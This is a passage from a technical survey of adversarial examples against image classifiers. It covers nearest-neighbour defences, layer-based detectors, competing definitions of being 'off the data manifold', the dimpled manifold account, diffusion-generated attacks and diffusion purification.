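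*Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019) describes a geometric argument by Khoury and Hadfield-Menell for the robustness of nearest-neighbour rules. The region where a given training point is the nearest one extends at right angles to the data surface, so moving an image straight off the surface does not change its label. NNK's normalised weights behave the same way in this situation. This property does not protect against an attacker who moves an image towards another class.

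An experiment on MNIST pixels in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) partly supports the argument. Changes of up to 0.5 per pixel reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained network to 0%, while a nearest-neighbour classifier still classified 78% of the altered images correctly. Attacks designed for the nearest-neighbour rule produced images that began to look like the target digit. But if pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.5 can turn any picture into uniform grey. No classifier can be robust to every change of that size, so the 78% depends on the choice of attack.

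All these results assume that the attacker's movement is limited in the space where the rule measures distance. This is true for neighbours in pixel space but not in an embedding, where a tiny pixel change can move an image a long way. *Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning* (2026) shows what a guarantee would require. Suppose that changing an input by δ alters its distance to any training point by at most κδ. The k-th neighbour can then move away by κδ while the next point moves closer by the same amount, so the set of neighbours stays the same as long as

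2κδ < d₍ₖ₊₁₎ − d₍ₖ₎,

where d₍ₖ₎ is the distance to the k-th nearest training point.

This condition is very hard to meet when many training images are at almost the same distance. If the 50th nearest image is at 22.0, the 51st is at 22.1 and κ is 1, the guarantee covers only changes smaller than 0.05, while changing every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 is a change of 1.74. The label of the single nearest neighbour is usually harder to change, because it depends on the gap between the nearest training image of the predicted class and the nearest of any other class. The NNK neighbour count can change even if the candidate set is guaranteed to stay the same, because the weights also depend on the exact similarities.

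A network that limits how far attacks can move an embedding would make the guarantees more useful. In *Deep Latent Defence*, Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019) add a nearest-neighbour detector to an adversarially trained network. They tested it against attackers with partial and full knowledge of the system, including one who specifically tried to evade the detector.

### Detectors since 2025

Several recent detectors use the network's own layers in place of training neighbours. Yun and colleagues argue that an attack causes an unusually large change at a few points between layers. They compared originals with altered copies for 12 combinations of dataset and network. The change grew beyond its normal range at one or more layers in 87.5% of attacked copies, but only 3.6% of harmlessly altered ones. A detector in use does not have the original image, so theirs checks whether small networks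 trained on clean images can reconstruct the earlier layers' outputs from the last layer's output. It also tests how stable the label is under slight changes to the image. They evaluated the detector on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, against standard attacks and attackers who knew about it.

Any detector that reads a classifier's internal layers becomes unusable when the classifier is replaced. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) adapts an existing detector to the new classifier, using a graph that links layers of the network rather than training images. The final tests on CIFAR-10, STL-10 and SVHN used four attacks, all aimed at the classifier and the detector together, a stricter threat model than in most earlier work. Overall, the adapted detector had a higher AUROC than one trained from scratch, although training from scratch remained competitive when there was very little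 data for the new classifier.

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a batch of incoming images with a reference set of clean ones. An older test compares the average embeddings of the two sets, and its detection rate fell from 91% with batches of 100 attacked images to 59% with batches of 20. USAD also compares how widely the embeddings are spread and how they react to random noise. Zhou and colleagues report that it detected attacks of up to 4/255 almost every time in batches of only ten. They also tested it on unseen attacks, attacks made against other networks and an adaptive attack, and they consider it robust to all three.

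Testing images in batches does not remove the false-alarm problem. The share of adversarial images in the tested batches ranged from 100% down to 20%. If only one image in 1,000 is adversarial, about 99% of batches of ten contain none, and nearly all the others contain just one, a smaller share than in any batch tested. At a false-alarm rate of 5% per batch, at most about 17% of flagged batches would contain an adversarial image, even if the test caught every one. Someone would still have to find the adversarial image in each of those batches. Zhou and colleagues also warn that harmless changes in the incoming images can trigger false alarms.

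## What it means for an image to be off the manifold

Researchers who detect adversarial or generated images by their local dimension, distance from clean embeddings or stability under small changes often explain their results by saying that these images are off the data manifold. That phrase has at least five definitions, and an image can meet one but not another.

### Five definitions

Let x be an image, written as a list of pixel values.

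1. Outside the support: some ball around x has zero probability of containing a photograph from the data distribution.
2. Away from the surface: the distance from x to the nearest point of a surface M, d(x, M) = min ‖x − m‖ over all m in M, is positive.
3. Low density: the probability density p(x) is below a chosen threshold ε.
4. Outside the training hull: x is not in the convex hull of the training images, the set of all their weighted averages.
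5. Weak support in an embedding: a score such as the NNK reconstruction error is higher for x than for 95% of held-out real images.

The first definition uses balls because any single image, real or fake, has probability zero under a continuous distribution. But if cameras add Gaussian noise, every possible image has positive density and lies inside the support, so the definition doesn't exclude any image. The same noise puts every real photograph slightly off any smooth surface, so the second definition needs a tolerance in practice.

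Park, Jung and colleagues (2025) chose the density definition for this reason in *Temporal Alignment Guidance*. They study diffusion sampling, in which the amount of noise in the image changes with each step t. They define the correct manifold at step t as the set of points where the density p_t(x) is at least a threshold ε_t, and call a sample off-manifold if it is outside that set. The definition doesn't fix ε_t, so the boundary can be anywhere from very strict to very loose.

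Density also depends on how a file stores brightness. Suppose the brightness b of a one-pixel image is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, so its density is 1 everywhere. If the file stores b² instead, the density becomes 1/(2b), which is 5 for a dark pixel (b = 0.1) and 0.56 for a bright one (b = 0.9). A threshold of 1 would now exclude the bright pixel, although the pictures are the same.

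| Definition | Depends on the training sample? | Depends on the metric or pixel scale? | Depends on a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the support | no | no | no |
| Away from the surface | no | only the size of the distance | only if a model approximates the surface |
| Low density | no | yes | only if a model estimates the density |
| Outside the training hull | yes | only if the scale changes non-linearly | not in pixel space |
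| Weak support in an embedding | yes | yes | yes |

Nobody knows the surface or the density for photographs, so every usable version of the second and third definitions depends on a model and its training images.

### Five images

The next table shows how the definitions apply to five images. The perturbed photograph is a test photograph with an imperceptible change. The midpoint is the pixel-by-pixel average of two training images, a truck and a frog, and looks like a double exposure.

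| Image | Outside the support | Away from the surface | Low density | Outside the hull | Weak embedding support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare real photograph | no | no, apart from noise | often | almost always | often |
| Exact copy of a training image | no | no, apart from noise | usually not | no | no |
| Slightly perturbed photograph | depends on camera noise | usually, by a little | depends on the threshold | almost always | depends on the change |
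| Convincing generated photograph | unknown | unknown, probably close | often not | almost always | not necessarily |
| Midpoint of two classes | probably | probably | probably | no | depends on the network |

Most people would want a definition to count the rare photograph as on the manifold and the double exposure as off it. The training hull excludes the rare photograph, along with almost every other new image, but contains the double exposure because a double exposure is a weighted average of two training images. Density and embedding support may exclude both. The support and the surface give the desired answers if the classes are well separated, but nobody can calculate either exactly for photographs.

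A perturbed photograph's distance from the surface depends on the size of the change as well as its direction. The slightly perturbed photograph can be no farther from the surface than the size of the change plus any noise it already had. Its embedding can still move far enough to have very weak support, as Shekkizhar and Ortega's adversarial images suggest.

### The training hull and "interpolation regions"

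Balestriero and colleagues define interpolation as when a new image lies inside the convex hull of the training images, and extrapolation as when it lies outside. They conclude that interpolation almost never happens in more than about 100 dimensions, whatever the intrinsic dimension of the data.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that data of high intrinsic dimension require extrapolation in this sense, because most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape is near its boundary. In a 100-dimensional ball, 99.4% of the volume is in the outermost 5% of the radius. Most of that outer layer lies outside the hull of a finite sample.

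Two later papers seem to disagree about embeddings. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that image classification requires significant extrapolation even in a 64-dimensional feature space. In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022), Bonnasse-Gahot compressed the last hidden layer's outputs with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reduce its input to a few numbers and rebuild it from them. Most test images were inside the training hull in this compressed space, which had fewer dimensions for better classifiers.

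Both results can be right, because a non-linear change of coordinates can move a point into or out of the hull. Suppose six training points are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. A new point on the circle, halfway between two neighbouring training points, is 0.13 outside their hull. If we describe each point by its angle instead, the new point is at 30°, between training points at 0° and 60°, so it is inside the hull. The centre of the circle is inside the original hull, but no other point in that hull is farther from its nearest training point.

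Two-dimensional plots can hide extrapolation. Balestriero and colleagues used eight popular plotting methods to draw the corners of a high-dimensional cube. Each corner lies outside the convex hull of the others, but many appeared to be surrounded in the plots. A plot that shows an image between two classes is therefore weak evidence that the image lies between them in the original space.

Given these results, the term "interpolation region" is of little use if it means the inside of the training hull. Nearly all test images are outside the hull and good classifiers still label them correctly, so being outside doesn't suggest that a classifier will be wrong. Bonnasse-Gahot also concludes that hull membership doesn't seem to be the relevant criterion. The term can still describe places where a weighted combination of nearby training images reconstructs an image with little error.

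Nearby training points show where the manifold lies better than the whole training set does. In *Manifold Attack*, Tran, Ngole-Mboula and Starck (2020) create extra training points by averaging an image with its nearest neighbours, assuming that the region between them is always on the manifold. On a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of two training points 0.2 apart is only 0.005 off the curve, but the midpoint of two points 1 apart is 0.13 off. The assumption is therefore reasonable where neighbours are close, but becomes weaker as they get sparser.

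### Evidence that adversarial images leave the surface

PixelDefend, a 2018 defence by Song, Kim and colleagues, is based on the observation that adversarial images tend to have low likelihood under a generative model. The model, PixelCNN, gives each pixel value a probability based on the values before it, and multiplies these probabilities to get the likelihood of the whole image.

A low likelihood is evidence of low density, not of a large distance. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a change that lowers the probability of each by 2% lowers the image's likelihood by a factor of about 10²⁷. Harmless noise can have the same effect. The likelihood also depends on how well the model can predict the pixels, so a plain grey square may get a higher likelihood than any photograph, although few people would call it a typical image.

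In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) split each adversarial perturbation into a part along the surface of natural images and a part perpendicular to it. To do this, they approximated the surface with an autoencoder and found the flat space that touches it near each test image.

The part of the perturbation along the surface was small and changed the image in recognisable ways. When the attack changed the label from 8 to 2, this part darkened the strokes that close the two loops. When the label changed from plane to ship, it coloured the grass blue like the sea. Adding only this part to the image barely changed the classifier's scores. The perpendicular part looked like noise, and adding it alone was almost enough to change the label.

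Even a perturbation in a random direction would have only a small part along the surface, though. According to Shamir and colleagues, typical autoencoders compress images to between a tenth and a hundredth of their original number of dimensions. A random perturbation would have only about 10% to 32% of its length along such a surface, because most of the image's dimensions are perpendicular to it.

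Attacks confined to directions perpendicular to the autoencoder's surface succeeded with changes only slightly larger than those of an unrestricted attack, while attacks along the surface needed much larger changes. Part of that gap arises because the surface has far fewer dimensions than the space perpendicular to it. For a classifier with a flat boundary in a random direction, confining an attack to a random tenth or hundredth of the dimensions makes the necessary change about 3 or 10 times as large. Running the same attack in random flat spaces with as many dimensions as the surface would show how much of the gap is due to the surface itself.

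The autoencoder adds another uncertainty because it compresses images mainly by discarding fine detail, including some that belongs to real photographs. A perturbation that changes this detail would count as perpendicular to the approximate surface even if real photographs vary in the same way.

### Adversarial images on the surface

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018), by Stutz, Hein and Schiele, confirms that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold but also finds adversarial examples on it. The researchers used a generative model to approximate the manifold where it was unknown. An attacker can then search the images the model can produce instead of changing pixels arbitrarily.

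Stutz and colleagues found that robustness to these on-manifold examples is closely related to accuracy on new images. This makes sense because the data distribution could produce any image on the manifold, including the ones the model gets wrong. Training on such examples improved accuracy. They also report that, for a fixed type of model, using more training data improved accuracy without reducing robustness to ordinary attacks. But an approximate manifold can include unrealistic images, so some of the on-manifold examples may be off the real manifold.

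It is easier to tell whether an input is off the manifold when the manifold is known exactly. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) placed two classes on two concentric spheres in many dimensions, so every point on either sphere is a legitimate input. A network that was almost always right on random points still made errors on the spheres themselves, and an attack could find them.

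Such rare errors can be close to nearly every point because the space has so many dimensions. Consider a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, with errors on 1% of its surface. The errors are farthest from other points, on average, when they form a single round cap. Nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere is close to any equator, and the edge of this cap is only about 0.1 from the equator parallel to it. Even in this arrangement, a typical point is therefore about 0.1 from an error, while two random points are about 1.41 apart.

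For photographs, this argument depends on the intrinsic dimension. With 26 dimensions, the larger of Pope and colleagues' two estimates for CIFAR-10, the same calculation gives a distance of about 0.46 instead of 0.1. An imperceptible change would probably be too small to cover that distance. Errors on the surface do exist, but geometry alone doesn't show that an attacker can reach them with a change that small.

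### The dimpled manifold account

Shamir and colleagues propose that adversarial images leave the surface, and that ordinary training places the decision boundary, where the classifier's label changes, just above or below that surface.

In their simplest picture, all images lie on a horizontal sheet inside a three-dimensional box, with red and blue training points spread across the sheet. One might expect a vertical wall between the colours. In a simulation, the boundary instead ran almost parallel to the sheet, with shallow dimples that took it just below the red points and just above the blue ones. According to this account, training has two phases:

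1. In a fast clinging phase, the boundary moves very close to the sheet.
2. In a slower dimpling phase, it bends to the correct side of the training points.

The classifier is trained only on points on the sheet, so training doesn't constrain its scores above or below it. If the scores change steeply in the vertical direction, shallow dimples are enough to separate neighbouring points of different colours. The same steepness lets an attacker change the label by moving a point a short way up or down. This move is perpendicular to the direction of the other class's images, so it looks like noise. On this account, adversarial training deepens the dimples.

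The account also fits the fact that random noise is harmless. In CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, a random perpendicular direction is almost at right angles to the direction that leads straight to the boundary, so random noise would have to be more than 50 times as large as the attack to move an image equally far towards the boundary.

In a 2019 experiment, Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network only on adversarial images, each with the wrong label that the attack had produced. The network still classified ordinary test images well. They attribute this to features that classifiers can use but people overlook.

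Shamir and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. Suppose the first network's boundary passes a distance ε below the cats and ε above the dogs. An attack moves each cat down by 2ε and each dog up by 2ε. The second network learns to classify the lowered cats as "dog", so its boundary lies ε above them, which is still ε below the original cats. By the same reasoning, its boundary is ε above the original dogs. An ordinary cat is therefore still on the "cat" side, although the second network's training data contained no correctly labelled cats. Shamir and colleagues regard the two explanations as complementary.

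The evidence for clinging is clearest in low dimensions, where we can see the boundary. With a ResNet-50 classifier on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell quickly in the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated. But Shamir and colleagues acknowledge that the distance was already small before training, as one would expect in many dimensions. A short distance also doesn't show that the boundary runs parallel to the surface. The perpendicularity tests address this, but they have the dimension-counting problem described above.

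The account doesn't yet explain why an attack on one network often fools another. Two networks' decision boundaries could lie close to the same surface and still have dimples in different directions. Shamir and colleagues list this transfer of attacks as the main open problem and suggest that the common shape of the image manifold may be part of the answer.

### Adversarial images made with diffusion models

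Attackers can now use a diffusion model to make adversarial images that are meant to stay close to natural ones. Collins, French and colleagues (2025), in *NatADiff*, distinguish three kinds by comparing the classifier's label with that of a perfect human observer:

- An unconstrained adversarial image is any image on which the two labels differ.
- A constrained one must also be within a distance ε of a natural image.
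- A natural one is itself a natural image, with no perturbation at all.

Every ordinary test error is a natural adversarial image by this definition. Shekkizhar and Ortega's classifier misclassified about 270 of CIFAR-10's test photographs. Whether adversarial images are off the manifold therefore depends partly on the kind of adversarial image.

Collins and colleagues show that a diffusion model can produce an ordinary constrained adversarial example when the attacked classifier steers each step towards a wrong label, although this is the obvious way to generate a natural one. The images made with and without steering differ only by an almost invisible perturbation. They suggest that the diffusion model pulls the sample towards natural images while the classifier pulls it towards the nearest wrong label, so the sample ends up in a small region of adversarial images very close to the manifold.

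NatADiff makes two main changes. It averages the classifier's output over several transformed copies of the image, since a fine perturbation rarely survives cropping or rotation. It also steers the diffusion model towards pictures that combine features of the true class and the wrong one. The method is meant to find errors such as mislabelling a shark on sand because the classifier relies on the sea to recognise sharks.

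NatADiff fooled the network it targeted about as often as the best existing attacks, and fooled other networks much more often. By FID, its images were also closer to real misclassified test images than images made with classifier steering alone. This supports the idea that networks share some errors on or near the manifold of natural images. But a picture with features of two classes can be ambiguous, so a label counted as an error may be correct.

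Human observers provide a separate check. In *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), 346 participants rated how modified each image seemed. An attack counted as imperceptible if its images' average rating was within 0.2 of the originals' average. None of the six attacks met this threshold, including three based on diffusion models.

The comparison uses the collection that supplied the originals, not an ideal of realism. Many ImageNet photographs are old, badly lit or low-resolution, so a sharper, cleaner version could be less typical of the collection. The result is evidence that these attacks produce images outside the distribution of their source photographs in a way people can notice. It doesn't directly test NatADiff, because Fazlija and colleagues consider only altered photographs, and NatADiff makes new images.

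### Projecting images back towards the data

If adversarial images are off the manifold, moving them back before classification might remove the attack. Each definition implies a different correction.

- With the support, any image inside it is an acceptable result, even one from the wrong class. If camera noise puts everything inside, there is nothing to correct.
- With the surface, the defence replaces x with the nearest point of M. This removes a small perpendicular change but keeps any change along the surface. A point midway between classes may have several nearest points, as the centre of a circle does.
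- With density, the defence moves x uphill until p(x) reaches the threshold. A rare real photograph would move too, and might lose the details that made it rare.
- With the training hull, the defence would alter nearly every unperturbed test photograph and leave the double exposure of a truck and a frog unchanged.
- With an embedding, the defence could replace the image's embedding with a weighted average of its neighbours. An attacked truck among the frogs would become a more typical frog. NNK's label may not change at all, because moving an embedding straight off its candidates' flat space leaves the normalised Gaussian weights as they were.

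Park and colleagues use the density version to repair diffusion samples, not to stop attacks. They train a small network to estimate which noise level a sample appears to have, then use the estimate to steer the sample back to where it should be. The correction worked much better on samples that had not strayed far. It lowered FID from 194 to 121 when they disturbed every sampling step slightly, but only from 410 to 361 when the disturbance was three times as large, even at the strongest setting.

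Adversarial purification is the best-known use of projection against attacks. One such method, DiffPure, adds noise to an image, removes it with a diffusion model, and passes the result to the classifier. Its developers reported 70.6% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images, but accuracy fell to about 46% in later evaluations with stronger attacks.

*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) found that purifying an attacked image moves it farther from the original. With the standard sampler, the average distance rose from 1.08 to 3.64. As a group, however, the attacked images became more like clean ones after purification, as measured by FID. A purified image can thus be closer to the data in general but farther from the photograph it came from.

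The protection comes instead from compression. Liu and Wei illustrate it with a Gaussian distribution, on which a small step of size h up the log density multiplies a displacement by 1 − h/σ², where σ² is the variance of the data in that direction. Suppose the variance is 1 along the surface and 0.01 across it, and h is 0.005. Each step keeps 99.5% of a displacement along the surface but only 50% of one across it. After ten steps, about 95% of the displacement along the surface remains, compared with 0.1% of the displacement across it. Their analysis and measurements indicate that diffusion models behave similarly, though not exactly like the Gaussian.

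The table shows results for three samplers on CIFAR-10. The attacker knows the random noise that the defence will use and can change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

| Sampler | Distance to the original after purification | Share of a small random change that remains | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (DDPM) | 3.64 | 23% | 23.7% |
| Noise removal only | 3.08 | 20% | 34.9% |
| Deterministic removal (DDIM) | 2.81 | 28% | 10.9% |

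DDIM's outputs are the closest to the originals, but DDIM protects the classifier least. Accuracy instead follows the amount of compression. Changing the strength of purification gave the same pattern, although too much purification also removes information the classifier needs to label clean images.

Randomness explains much of the rest. When the defence drew fresh noise that the attacker didn't know, accuracy with DDPM was 71.9% against a standard attack and 59.3% against one that averaged over many noise draws. Researchers disagree about which test is fair. A real attacker may not know the noise, so 23.7% could be too pessimistic. But Liu and Wei argue that even the averaging attack is far from the best possible one. The higher figures partly measure how hard the attack is to calculate.

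Compressing the directions that lead off the manifold does little against errors along it. NatADiff's images are designed to lack the fine perturbation that a purifier removes, and a misclassified natural test image has no such perturbation. Collins and colleagues cite earlier findings that natural adversarial images get past many common defences for this reason.
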